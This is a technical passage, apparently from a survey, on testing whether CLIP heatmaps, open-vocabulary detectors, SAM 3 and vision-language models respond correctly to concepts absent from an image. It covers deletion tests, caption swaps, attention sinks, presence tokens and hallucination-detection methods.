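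The share also varied greatly between concepts. In a version of CLIP trained on the LAION dataset, it averaged 0.92 for "sheep" and 0.07 for "snowboard", even though both objects were in the pictures. So almost no heat on the expected region for "snowboard" would be weak evidence that the snowboard is absent. The fifth step of the procedure is meant to detect this problem.

Baniecki and colleagues extended the measure to pictures with several objects. In one example, the picture shows a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and the caption names only the banana and the cat. Their score rewards positive attribution between each named object and its words, and negative attribution between the unnamed objects and those words:

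$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{matching}}\max(e,0)+\sum_{\text{mismatched}}\max(-e,0)}{\sum_{\text{all}}|e|}$$

Here e is the attribution to a patch-word pair. This is an absent-concept test in reverse, with objects missing from the caption instead of the picture. An ordinary heatmap cannot pass because it gives each patch only one number for the whole caption. However, PGR is a ratio, so a map at a tenth of the strength gets the same result.

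#### Change in score after deletion

Deletion is the only one of the four measures that runs the model again, on an altered image. If removing the patches that show the dog lowers the score for "a tractor", the heat on the dog was faithful. The drop should be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random patches, because almost any damage to a picture can change its score.

Moeller and colleagues removed patches one at a time, starting with the hottest, and computed the area under the curve of remaining scores, which is smaller when the score falls faster. For the OpenAI model, the area was 16.33 with their method, 20.47 with random removal and 23.97 with output-layer patch-text maps. Removing the hottest patches in the output-layer maps therefore lowered the score less than removing random patches. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's ordinary patch vectors favour the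 background.

The colour that replaces deleted patches, the number removed at each step and the order of removal should stay the same for every caption. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculated deletion-based measures inconsistently, and that the differences could significantly change the results. The measures were also statistically unreliable, so rankings of heatmap methods based on them may not be trustworthy.

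### Swapping one object in a caption

Changing the caption avoids the problem of damaged pictures. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a true caption with a different but plausible one, so the new caption still read normally. They did this for two sets of captions. The first was a sample of 100 image-caption pairs from COCO, which they annotated by hand. The second came from an automatic procedure called Hard Negative Captions (HNC), which uses lists of the objects in a picture and their relations to build short subject-predicate-object captions, like "dog chasing ball".

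They then computed two differences for each pair:

$$\delta_S=S(I,\text{false})-S(I,\text{true}),\qquad \delta_A=A_R(\text{new word})-A_R(\text{original word})$$

The first is the change in similarity score for image I. In the second, $A_R$ is the attribution between a word and the patches in box R, which marks the original object. If "cat" replaces the word "dog", $\delta_A$ is negative when "cat" gets less attribution in box R than "dog" did.

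| Captions | Score fell | Attribution to the original object's box fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, annotated by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HNC, generated automatically | 89.1% | 74.1% |

Moeller and colleagues studied several versions of CLIP, including OpenAI's originals and open reproductions, but don't say which one produced these results. They also must not have used exactly 100 pairs, because 95.2 per cent of 100 isn't a whole number. With about 100 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent.

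The COCO results are good evidence that both the score and the heatmap usually respond to the object's name. A method that ignored the caption would have given a $\delta_A$ of zero every time. But the percentages count only the direction of each change, so a 1 per cent fall in attribution counts as much as a 90 per cent fall. The heatmap for a false word could be only slightly weaker and still show a bright patch on the dog.

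The HNC result is more mixed. The score fell in 89.1 per cent of the pairs, but the attribution to the object's box fell in only 74.1 per cent, so in at least 15 per cent of the pairs the score fell and the attribution did not. In those pairs, something other than the original object's region must have lowered the score. In about a quarter of all HNC pairs, the false word got at least as much attribution on the object as the true one. This is close to what Bilgiç and colleagues call an explanation hallucination.

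Part of the gap may be due to the captions. The OpenAI ViT-B/16 model also located present objects less well on HNC, with a median share of 57.0 per cent compared with 72.3 on COCO. If the method places little attribution on the dog for the word "dog", that attribution can fall less when the word changes to "cat".

The experiment also lacks a control for the words. If "cat" tends to get less attribution than "dog" on any picture, $\delta_A$ will be negative whether or not the model recognises the dog. The crossed design from the earlier sections would solve this by repeating the swap on a picture of a cat and checking that the difference changes sign.

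A second experiment by Moeller and colleagues comes closer to such a control. They chose COCO pictures with at least two different objects, each appearing once, and captions that named both. They measured the attribution between each word and each object. It was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases between a word and its own object, and negative in 65.6 per cent between a word and another object, or 70.1 per cent after further training on COCO. The same words and regions appear in both comparisons, so a general preference for one word can't explain the whole pattern.

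These negative values are useful because they show evidence against a match, not just a lack of evidence for one. Clipping the map at zero would remove them. In about a third of cases, however, the attribution between the word and the wrong object was not negative. Moeller and colleagues often saw positive values in scenes such as tennis courts, kitchens and bathrooms, where the same objects tend to appear together. In a separate review of about 200 localisation failures per model, such scenes accounted for roughly half. An absent object that usually occurs in the scene is therefore a harder test for both the heatmap and the score.

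Moeller and colleagues also caution that they computed attributions inside the network, not at the pixels. By that stage, the network has mixed information between patches, so some attribution in the dog's box could reflect evidence from the lawn.

### Finding the word that does not fit

An attribution map can cover the words of a caption instead of the picture. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024) used such a map in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* to find words that do not match the picture. Their method, CLIP4DM, flagged "snowboard" in the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope".

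CLIP4DM works on the attention matrices in the text encoder. It multiplies every attention value by its gradient and averages over the last three layers and all H heads:

$$R=\frac{1}{3H}\sum_{l}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_l^h}\odot A_l^h$$

Here $A_l^h$ is the attention matrix of head h in layer l, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. CLIP takes the caption vector from the position of the end marker, so the row of R for that marker gives a value for each token. CLIP4DM averages these values over the tokens of each word and usually flags a word if the average is below −0.00005. Earlier methods of this type set negative values to zero, which would remove the evidence CLIP4DM uses.

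Nam and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks. FOIL and nocaps-FOIL contain captions that usually replace one object with a similar one. In HAT, AI models wrote the captions and people marked the errors. SeeTRUE-Feedback and Rich-HF cover a wider range of mismatches, many in pictures from image generators. The table shows the results with ViT-H/14, a large open version of CLIP.

| Benchmark | Measure | CLIP4DM | Best other method without task-specific training | Best fine-tuned model |
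|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | Wrong word found | 83.6% | 79.0% | not tested |
| nocaps-FOIL | Wrong word found | 71.6% | 45.2% | not tested |
| HAT | A wrong word found | 34.8% | 20.3% | not tested |
| SeeTRUE-Feedback | Agreement in meaning with the correct answer | 0.660 | 0.560 | 0.785 |
| Rich-HF | F1, which combines precision and recall | 0.427 | 0.344 | 0.439 |

The FOIL result is impressive because the captions average about 11 words, so guessing would find the wrong word only about a tenth of the time. The closest competitor also used COCO's object labels, which CLIP4DM doesn't need. CLIP evidently holds information about which word is wrong, although it gives the whole caption a single score.

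On FOIL and nocaps-FOIL, though, CLIP4DM always selects the word with the lowest value, even if nothing in the caption is wrong. In two correct captions, it selected a full stop and the word "medium". An automatic threshold that finds a foreground in every heatmap has the same problem. The accuracy figures measure how well the method finds existing errors, but not whether it avoids flagging words in correct captions.

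Rich-HF does test this, because the method can flag several words or none. With a looser threshold of −0.00001, it found 51.6 per cent of the wrong words, but only 36.5 per cent of the words it flagged were wrong. With the usual threshold, it found only 23.1 per cent of the wrong words, but 48.7 per cent of the words it flagged were wrong. Many of the false alarms on HAT were background features or small objects, such as "stairs", "sky" and "television". A negative value therefore doesn't show that an object is absent, since the object may be one that CLIP detects poorly.

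Nam and colleagues also compared CLIP4DM with a deletion test, which removes each word in turn and selects the one whose removal raises the score most. The deletion test identified the erroneous word in 56.6 per cent of the nocaps-FOIL captions, compared with 71.6 per cent for CLIP4DM. Deletion measures a real change in the score, but it also makes the caption shorter and often ungrammatical. The comparison shows that the map that best finds human-labelled errors need not best predict the effect of deleting a word.

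To judge a whole caption, Nam and colleagues combined the negative values with the similarity score in a measure called F-CLIPScore:

$$F=(1-S)\sum_{j:\,w_j<\epsilon}w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the value of word j and ε is the threshold. F is zero if no word falls below the threshold, and negative otherwise. On nocaps-FOIL, it separated true and false captions better than the ordinary score, with an average precision of 0.794 compared with 0.722.

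But F-CLIPScore can fail badly when a caption has almost nothing to do with the picture. Nam and colleagues found that the gradients then spread over many tokens, so few fall below the threshold. A completely false caption can therefore score near zero, which is the best possible result. This is a serious weakness for absent-concept tests that use unrelated objects or invented words. The method suits captions that are mostly true. For other captions, it should be used alongside the ordinary similarity score.

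Results also depend on how a caption is made false. In SugarCrepe, another benchmark, the task is to choose between a true caption and a false one. When the false caption added an object, F-CLIPScore was 88.9 per cent accurate, compared with 78.3 per cent for the ordinary score. When the false caption replaced an object, F-CLIPScore was slightly less accurate than the ordinary score, at 92.1 compared with 94.1 per cent. Nam and colleagues suspect that longer captions tend to get higher ordinary scores whether or not they are true, which is another reason to match the length of target and control captions.

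### A red face on a blue bird

The indigo bunting comparison in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* is one of the few recent tests of image heatmaps with a deliberately absent concept. The table gives its results for the fitting concept and the wrong one:

| Measure | "a blue-gray body" | "a red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest patch is on the bird | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of heat on the bird | 50.7% | 3.1% |
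| Overlap of the top 10% of patches with the bird | 42.3% | 1.9% |
| Overlap of the top 20% of patches with the bird | 40.8% | 4.4% |

Overlap here is the area shared by the marked patches and the bird, divided by the total area they cover together. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 58 and 1 out of 60 photographs.

The difference is large and consistent, so the location of the heat depends on the concept. For "a red face", the hottest patch landed on the bird in only 1.7 per cent of the photographs, less often than a random patch would have. The chance rate can be estimated from the overlap figures. Five marked patches can't overlap by 42.3 per cent with a bird of more than about 12 patches, and ten can't overlap by 40.8 per cent with a bird of fewer than about 4. The bird therefore typically filled between 4 and 12 of the 49 patches, and a random patch would have landed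 on it roughly 8 to 24 per cent of the time.

The numbers don't establish that the red-face maps were empty. The 10 per cent threshold marks about five patches however small their values, so five faint patches of sky would have the same zero overlap with the bird as five bright ones. The other measures have the same limitation, because multiplying every value in a map by ten doesn't change them.

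An entirely blank map would not stand out either, because it would usually count as a miss, just like a map with strong heat on the background. When all the values are equal, software that looks for the hottest patch commonly returns the first one, in the top left corner, which is rarely part of the bird. The study shows one photograph in which the heat for "a red face" is close to zero, but the averages don't show how often this happened.

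The raw values might show that a concept is absent, but only if they are taken before the study normalizes them. The study converts each patch vector into values for thousands of named concepts, then divides each patch's values by the largest absolute value among them. After this division, a patch of plain sky with weak responses to every concept has the same maximum absolute value as a patch of the bird with strong responses.

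The choice of control also allows other explanations. "A red face" differs from "a blue-gray body" in both colour and body part, so the test can't show which difference affected the map. "A red body" would change only the colour, and "a blue-gray wheel" only the part. Photographs of a bird with a red face would also help. If the map for "a red face" had low values on that bird too, the low values on the indigo bunting would not be due to the absence of a red face.

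### Why inspecting heatmaps by eye is weak evidence

Researchers often show a few heatmaps and let readers judge them. *ExpAlign* (2026), for instance, shows heatmaps for a picture of a girl in a sailor uniform, using "sailor uniform" as the positive prompt and "black sailor uniform" as the false one. The heat for the false prompt is spread more evenly over the background. One would hope to see this after changing a single attribute, but it is only one picture. It would be much better evidence to measure the total magnitude of the heat and the share on the uniform over many pictures.

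*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people read heatmaps when the correct answer was known. The researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a word printed in each picture. In some training sets the word always matched the picture, and in others it was often wrong. A network could learn to rely on the object, the printed word or both. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without the words. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the object.

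They then showed heatmaps from two of these networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person did six tasks, covering the three classes and two kinds of gradient-based heatmap. In each task, participants saw four photographs with their heatmaps, rated how important the object and the printed word were to the network, and said how confident they were.

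People identified the more important of the two only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of heatmap led people to the correct answer, the other did not.

The study used older heatmap methods and ordinary classifiers, so the 52 per cent doesn't carry over to current methods for CLIP. It also doesn't show whether people misread good heatmaps or correctly read bad ones. Measuring the share of attribution on the printed words would have helped separate these explanations. Confidence didn't predict accuracy, which is a good reason not to rely on an impression that a tractor map "looks empty".

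The same paper introduced an early control for absent or meaningless concepts. Its method, TCAV, represents a concept such as "striped" by a direction inside the network. To find this direction, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the network's responses to pictures of stripes from those to random pictures. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class.

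A random collection of pictures also produces a direction and therefore a score, just as an invented word produces a heatmap. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5, the value expected if a step in its direction were equally likely to raise or lower the output. This test removed some misleading results, including a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer. With 500 repetitions, however, even a small difference from 0.5 can be significant, so the size of the score still matters.

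For heatmaps, many control captions can serve the same purpose as the random pictures. In the earlier example, 91 per cent of the positive attribution for "a dog" was on the dog. If 60 of 99 absent concepts have at least as high a share on the dog, the empirical p-value is (60+1)/(99+1) = 0.61, and the location of the heat gives no reason to think that the map responds to the word "dog". If none of the 99 has a total magnitude as high as that of "a dog", the p-value for magnitude is 0.01, and magnitude distinguishes "a dog" from the absent concepts.

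## Testing detectors and models that answer in words

CLIP gives every caption a score, but some models can indicate that a photograph contains no tractor. An object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it finds, can return no boxes. A segmentation model can return no outlines, and a chatbot that accepts images can answer "no". If one of these models reports a tractor in the photograph of the dog, testers can count that as an error without deciding how bright a heatmap patch must be to qualify as a response. The test also needs images that show the concept, because a detector that never returned a box would pass every test with absent objects.

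### A tractor on a golden retriever

Open-vocabulary detectors search an image for any word or phrase that a user enters. In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) show one such detector, Grounding DINO, labelling a golden retriever as a tractor with high confidence. Common benchmarks don't reveal this problem because nearly all their images contain at least one of the classes in the prompt.

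To measure it, they used the explicitly negative labels in the LVIS dataset. The test has four steps:

1. Prompt the detector with one label at a time, using both the present and the absent categories listed for the image.
2. Count every box that the detector returns for an absent category as a false positive, if its confidence is above a threshold t.
3. Compute the background false positive rate, the average number of these boxes per absent category.
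4. Raise t until the rate falls to a chosen value, such as 0.01, and measure how well the detector still finds the objects that are present.

If $B_n(t)$ is the number of boxes for the nth combination of image and absent category, and there are N combinations, the rate is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{bg}}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}B_n(t)$$

Unlike an ordinary false positive rate, this one can exceed 1, because a single prompt can produce several boxes. LLMDet Swin-B, a detector from 2025, returns an average of 2.4 false boxes for each absent category at a threshold of 0.25. A rate of 0.75 could mean that 75 per cent of the images get one false box each, or that 25 per cent get three.

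The table shows average precision, which combines the share of present objects that a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. Its maximum is 1.

| Detector | Type | No limit on false boxes | Rate of 0.05 | Rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet Swin-B | Early fusion | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| GLIP Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.116 |
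| OV-DINO Swin-T | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.316 | 0.274 |
| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.189 |

Late-interaction detectors process the image and the prompt separately and compare the resulting vectors at the end, as CLIP does. Early-fusion detectors mix the prompt into the image features before they decide where the objects are. LLMDet does a third better than OV-DINO on the usual benchmark measure, which sets no limit on false boxes, but OV-DINO does almost six times better than LLMDet when the limit is one false box per hundred absent categories. OV-DINO is therefore the better choice for finding tractors in a set of photographs that mostly have none.

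The choice of absent category seems to matter little. Ruis and colleagues compared 57 common classes with the other 1,146, and both groups averaged 2.3 false boxes per class and image. The number of false boxes was moderately correlated with the number of medium and large objects in the image (r = 0.34). Ruis and colleagues suggest that the detector first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, then applies whatever label is in the prompt. If so, the box around the golden retriever is well placed but mislabeled, much like a "cat" heatmap that highlights a dog.

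### Why attention cannot select nothing

Ruis and colleagues trace the false boxes to the layers that mix the prompt into the image. In these layers, each image patch i collects information from the prompt's tokens, with weights

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how well patch i matches token j. Like CLIP's percentages, the weights for each patch add up to 1. In a simplified case where "tractor" is the only token, the false box arises as follows:

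1. Every patch gives "tractor" a weight of 1, however poor the match.
2. The patches that show the dog therefore take in information about tractors.
3. The detector proposes a box around the dog, since it is clearly an object, and gathers the features inside the box.
4. The last stage compares these features with the word "tractor", finds tractor information in them and returns a confident box.

Training does little to prevent this if every training image contains at least one class from the prompt, because the detector only has to learn to keep irrelevant information weaker than information about the correct class. When the image contains no class from the prompt, the irrelevant information is the strongest available. This would explain why the tractor box usually disappears when the prompt also includes "grass", which matches some of the patches. Adding a second absent object doesn't help,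 because the detector picks one of the two.

The proposed remedy adds attention sinks, extra tokens that don't refer to any object. If eight sinks match a patch as well as "tractor" does, the weight on "tractor" falls from 1 to 1/9. The detector treats the sinks as additional classes, and the user discards any box labeled as a sink. This requires no training. Depending on the detector, the best sinks were random vectors, the average of all the word vectors in the vocabulary, or the string "[()]".

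| Detector | Average precision at a rate of 0.01 | With sinks | Average precision with no limit | With sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP Swin-T | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.333 | 0.302 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.396 | 0.359 |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.076 | 0.214 | 0.407 | 0.426 |
| LLMDet Swin-T | 0.045 | 0.223 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | 0.047 | 0.222 | 0.466 | 0.499 |
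| LLMDet Swin-L | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.488 | 0.502 |

Every detector improves at the strict limit, and the two smaller versions of LLMDet improve almost fivefold. They still don't reach OV-DINO's 0.274 at that limit, but at a rate of 0.05, LLMDet Swin-B with sinks scores 0.349 to OV-DINO's 0.316. Most of the remaining false boxes are understandable mistakes, such as labelling a Labrador as a Cocker Spaniel.

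Sinks also push some real objects below the confidence threshold, which lowers the average precision of GLIP and Grounding DINO by 0.03 to 0.04 when there is no limit on false boxes. In one photograph, LLMDet missed a bicycle that it had found without sinks. Users also have to choose the best kind of sink separately for each detector, although 64 labelled images were enough to do so.

The gains support the explanation, since letting attention go elsewhere removes most of the false boxes. The last part of the explanation, about how the detector sets its confidence, is still a hypothesis.

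Ruis and colleagues doubt that training on more absent objects would solve the problem, because there are too many combinations of images and missing things. At a rate of 0.01, the average precision of Grounding DINO, which had been trained on COCO, fell from 0.546 to 0.293 on COCO's own classes. On the much larger set of LVIS classes, it fell from 0.396 to 0.037, although the photographs come from the same collection. Later versions trained with many more absent objects still detected things that weren't in the image, and one labelled a red panda as Jenga blocks.

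### Predicting presence separately

SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta, gives some reason to be more optimistic about training. It also mixes the prompt into the image features through attention, but it has a separate output for whether the concept is in the image at all. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, call the part that produces this output the presence token. The score for a candidate object i is

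$$\text{score}_i=P(\text{concept present})\times P(i\text{ matches}\mid\text{concept present})$$

By default, SAM 3 returns only objects that score at least 0.5, so it returns none if the presence estimate is below 0.5. Unlike attention weights, this estimate isn't part of a fixed total, so it can be close to zero for "tractor" even when that is the only prompt.

Carion and colleagues measure how well a model recognises presence with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

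$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "present" and "absent" decisions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 if every decision is correct and about 0 for guessing. The main measure, cgF1, is the coefficient multiplied by a score from 0 to 100 for the quality of the outlines when the concept is present. On a benchmark that includes many plausible but absent phrases, SAM 3 reached a cgF1 of 54.1, compared with 72.8 for people. LLMDet reached 6.5 and Grounding DINO 3.3. An earlier version of SAM turned their boxes into outlines.

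The presence token accounts for only part of this result. In shorter training runs, adding it raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the outline quality score from 65.4 to 63.4. In a separate set of runs, adding 30 phrases per training image for plausible but absent concepts raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68. Training on absent concepts can evidently work for an early-fusion model, at least with a dataset as large as SAM 3's, which has 4 million different phrases.

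SAM 3 is easier to mislead with edited pictures. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change one aspect of an object, then prompted models with a concept that the change suggested. For example, they gave a suitcase a giraffe pattern and asked for a "giraffe", or put a teddy bear in the snow and asked for a "polar bear". Across 2,146 such pictures, SAM 3 accepted 21.2 per cent of the false prompts. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a separate detector with an older segmentation model, accepted 94.5 per cent.

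SAM 3 accepted 66.3 per cent of the false prompts after a change of material, compared with 10.3 per cent after a change of surface pattern and 7.9 per cent after a change of surroundings. When the material changed, the false prompt might be "real airplane" for a cloud in the shape of an airplane, or "living dove" for a crystal sculpture. The shape matches the noun, so rejecting these prompts depends on the words "real" and "living". The 66.3 per cent may therefore reflect trouble with adjectives more than a tendency to detect absent objects. Having GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's results reduced the error rate for changed materials to 29.2 per cent but raised the rate for changed surroundings to 12.0 per cent.

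The presence estimate can also reject things that are there. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, prompted SAM 3 with phrases that don't name a type of object, such as "camouflaged object", "shadow" and "edges". SAM 3 accepted the phrase in only 2 per cent of a set of photographs that all contain a camouflaged object, and the overlap between its result and the true outlines was 0.010. Fixing the presence estimate at 1, with nothing else changed, raised the overlap to 0.469. So SAM 3 had located many of the objects, but the presence estimate suppressed them. The newer SAM 3.1 accepts these phrases about as rarely.

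Results depend heavily on wording. SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93 per cent of photographs of transparent things, but "see-through object" in only 1 per cent. Yet its map of matching pixels, taken before the presence estimate is applied, was nearly as accurate for "see-through object" (overlap of 0.840) as for "glass" (0.878).

Wu and colleagues then trained their own version, UNVEIL, which learns to produce the map separately from learning to decide whether the concept is present. The table compares how often each version returned something for a present concept and nothing for an absent one.

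| Version | Responds when the concept is present | Returns nothing when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3, presence fixed at 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| SAM 3 with light additional training | 98.2% | 89.2% |
| UNVEIL without its presence decision | 100.0% | 9.9% |
| UNVEIL | 98.8% | 84.7% |

The original SAM 3 returns nothing for 99.6 per cent of absent concepts, but this is weak evidence that it recognises absence, because it also returns nothing for most of the present ones. Its failure to find present concepts is specific to unusual phrases, since it typically accepts the names of ordinary objects in 99 per cent of the images that show them. Without a presence decision (fourth row), the model draws a region for nine in ten absent concepts, which resembles the problem with CLIP's heatmaps.

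### Yes-or-no questions and captions

The best-known test of this kind for models that answer in words is the POPE benchmark, which uses questions such as "Is there a tractor in the image?". The important figure is how often the model answers "yes" about absent objects, considered together with its answers about present ones.

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, POPE-style questions about 108 COCO photographs. The model answered "yes" for the main object in 96 per cent of the photographs and for an absent object in 7 per cent, or about eight photographs. An object counted as absent if COCO had no label for it in the photograph, so a few of the "yes" answers about absent objects could be correct.

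They then tried to cause false answers by concept injection, which adds a direction that represents a concept to the model's internal activations. If h is the vector for one token in some layer and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,v$$

With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original. The direction for "dog", for instance, is the model's activations for the message "Tell me about dog" minus the average for 50 unrelated words. There are also visual directions, which come from the activations for pictures.

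| Change to the model | False "yes" about the absent object | Captions that mention the absent object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0% |
| Injecting the absent object | 12–19% | 5–87% |
| Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction | Similar to the row above | 0% |

Injecting a random direction had a similar effect to injecting "dog", so the rise from 7 per cent to between 12 and 19 doesn't depend on the concept and isn't evidence that injecting "dog" makes the model detect a dog. Disturbing the activations may make the model's answers about the image less reliable.

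The captions did depend on the concept, since the model mentioned the absent object only when that object's direction was injected. Injecting a text direction while the model was writing its answer produced a mention 5 per cent of the time with α = 0.2 and 42 per cent with α = 0.4. Adding a visual direction to the image tokens produced one 87 per cent of the time. A caption is a more specific test here because the request doesn't name the object, whereas the yes-or-no question includes the word "dog" and allows only two answers.

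Asking the model where an idea came from isn't a reliable check either. In another experiment, Gemma was shown a blank grey image, told that a "thought" might be injected, and asked to name both the thought and the main object in the image. When a visual direction was added to the image tokens, the model named the injected concept as a visible object in almost half the trials and hardly ever reported an injection. These experiments show one way a false object can get into a description, but not how often this happens without intervention.

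Captions are harder to score than yes-or-no answers because a model can name an object without claiming that it is there. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't mean that the picture shows people. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) collected 25,497 mentions of objects in captions from five models and separated claims from four other uses: negations, guesses, descriptions of a purpose, and objects that appear only in a picture or logo within the image. CHAIR, a standard measure of hallucinations (claims about objects that aren't there), compares the words in a caption with the image's labels. It counted about half of these other uses as hallucinations.

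This matters more for newer models. Hallucinations made up 28.2 per cent of the claims from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, compared with 5.7 to 8.9 per cent for four newer models. The newer models' output also contains more guesses and qualified statements, so mentions that aren't claims make up an estimated 28 to 37 per cent of what CHAIR counts as their hallucinations, compared with about 2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

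### Internal signs of a hallucinated object

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found no systematic difference in LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image between real and hallucinated objects in layers 20 to 27, where that attention is strongest. They used captions the model wrote for 500 COCO photographs to test the common assumption that a model pays less attention to the image when it writes about an object that isn't there, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one. If the assumption held, attention might reveal the mistake.

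A word's position in the caption can create a false difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects. According to *HaloProbe* (2026), attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. Suppose that attention is 0.30 for every object early in the caption and 0.10 for every object late in it. If 80 per cent of the real objects and 20 per cent of the hallucinated ones come early, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.14 for hallucinated ones, even though attention in this example depends only on position. When *HaloProbe* compared words at the same position, hallucinated objects often received at least as much attention as real ones.

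*Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) instead looks at how attention spreads over the image, and reports that it is compact for real objects and scattered for hallucinated ones. Attention can differ in this way even when its total is the same. But in the examples Wang and colleagues show, attention converges on specific regions for both real and hallucinated objects, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

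Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, checked how much several detection methods depend on a word's position in the caption. Their baseline predicted hallucinations from position alone. They also replaced the image with a blank grey one while keeping the caption and the correct answers the same. A method that relies on the image should do no better than chance on this test. The AUROC values below are averages over six models, and the last column is for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

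| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Performance with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Position of the word in the caption | 0.797 | Unchanged |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 0.813 | Barely changes |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words of the caption | 0.812 | Barely changes |
| GLSim | Similarity of the word to the image patches and the end of the prompt | 0.795 | Falls to just above chance |
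| Internal Confidence | Whether the image patches predict the word | 0.762 | Falls to chance or below |

The two attention methods have the highest averages, but they hardly do better than the word's position alone and barely use the image. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by deleting the sentences before an object, which moves it forward in the caption. They compared this with replacing those sentences with uninformative text. The change in position explained 93 per cent of the resulting drop in SVAR's scores and 98 per cent of the drop in PAS's. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations came earlier and both methods fell to near chance. On some of the other models, however, some methods responded to both position and the image.

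Internal Confidence uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to an internal vector h:

$$p(\text{word}\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)_{\text{word}}$$

Here W is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into scores for every word in the vocabulary. These probabilities also add up to 1, but they are spread over tens of thousands of words and word fragments. For a patch of fur, most of the probability can therefore go to "dog" or "fur", with almost none left for "tractor". An attention layer can't do this if "tractor" is its only option.

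Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the patches that received the most attention. For a real suitcase, these patches predicted fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For a hallucinated mobile phone, the model had attended to a blurry patch on the ground, but that patch didn't predict the word. *MAP* (2025) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5. At least some internal vectors gave a high probability to objects in the image, while most gave a very low probability to objects that weren't there.

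Wang and colleagues also covered the patches with the most attention and had the model write the caption again. In about two-thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something in the picture, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that it called a bowl. In the other third, the object remained and attention moved to a different region. Wang and colleagues suggest that the context had already determined the word, and that the model attends to some part of the image before naming any object. This resembles what happens in early-fusion detectors, although these models can also attend to the text.

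Classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors depend less on position. When Hsu and colleagues compared real and hallucinated objects at matching positions, PAS fell to chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53, while a classifier trained on the internal vectors reached 0.76 to 0.89. But a classifier can also learn how hallucinations are worded. One that used a language model given only the caption still reached 0.82 to 0.88 on the four newer models. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a method uses the image, and repeating the test with a blank image is a simple way to find out.

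## Deciding whether the model or the heatmap method failed

A strong heatmap for "a tractor" on the photograph of the dog may mean that CLIP responded to something in the picture, or that the attribution method highlighted regions that the score didn't depend on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either from the side effects of altering an image. Comparing the score with the raw map narrows down the possibilities, and further checks can rule out some of the rest.

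### Four combinations of score and raw map

In the table, the score for an absent concept's caption is high if it exceeds the scores of most control captions on the same image. A raw map is strong if its total magnitude is close to that of a map for a concept that is present.

| Score | Raw map | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | A look-alike part or the context raised the score; or the object is in the image after all | Look at the image again, then remove the highlighted region and see whether the score falls |
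| High | Weak | The caption scores high with most images; or the method missed the evidence | Score the caption on unrelated images, then try a method whose values add up to the score |
| Low | Strong | Evidence for and against the concept cancels out; or the heat is a default map | Add up the signed values, then compare the map with the one for an empty string |
| Low | Weak | Neither the model nor the method responds to the concept here; or neither ever responds to it | Repeat the test on images that show the concept |

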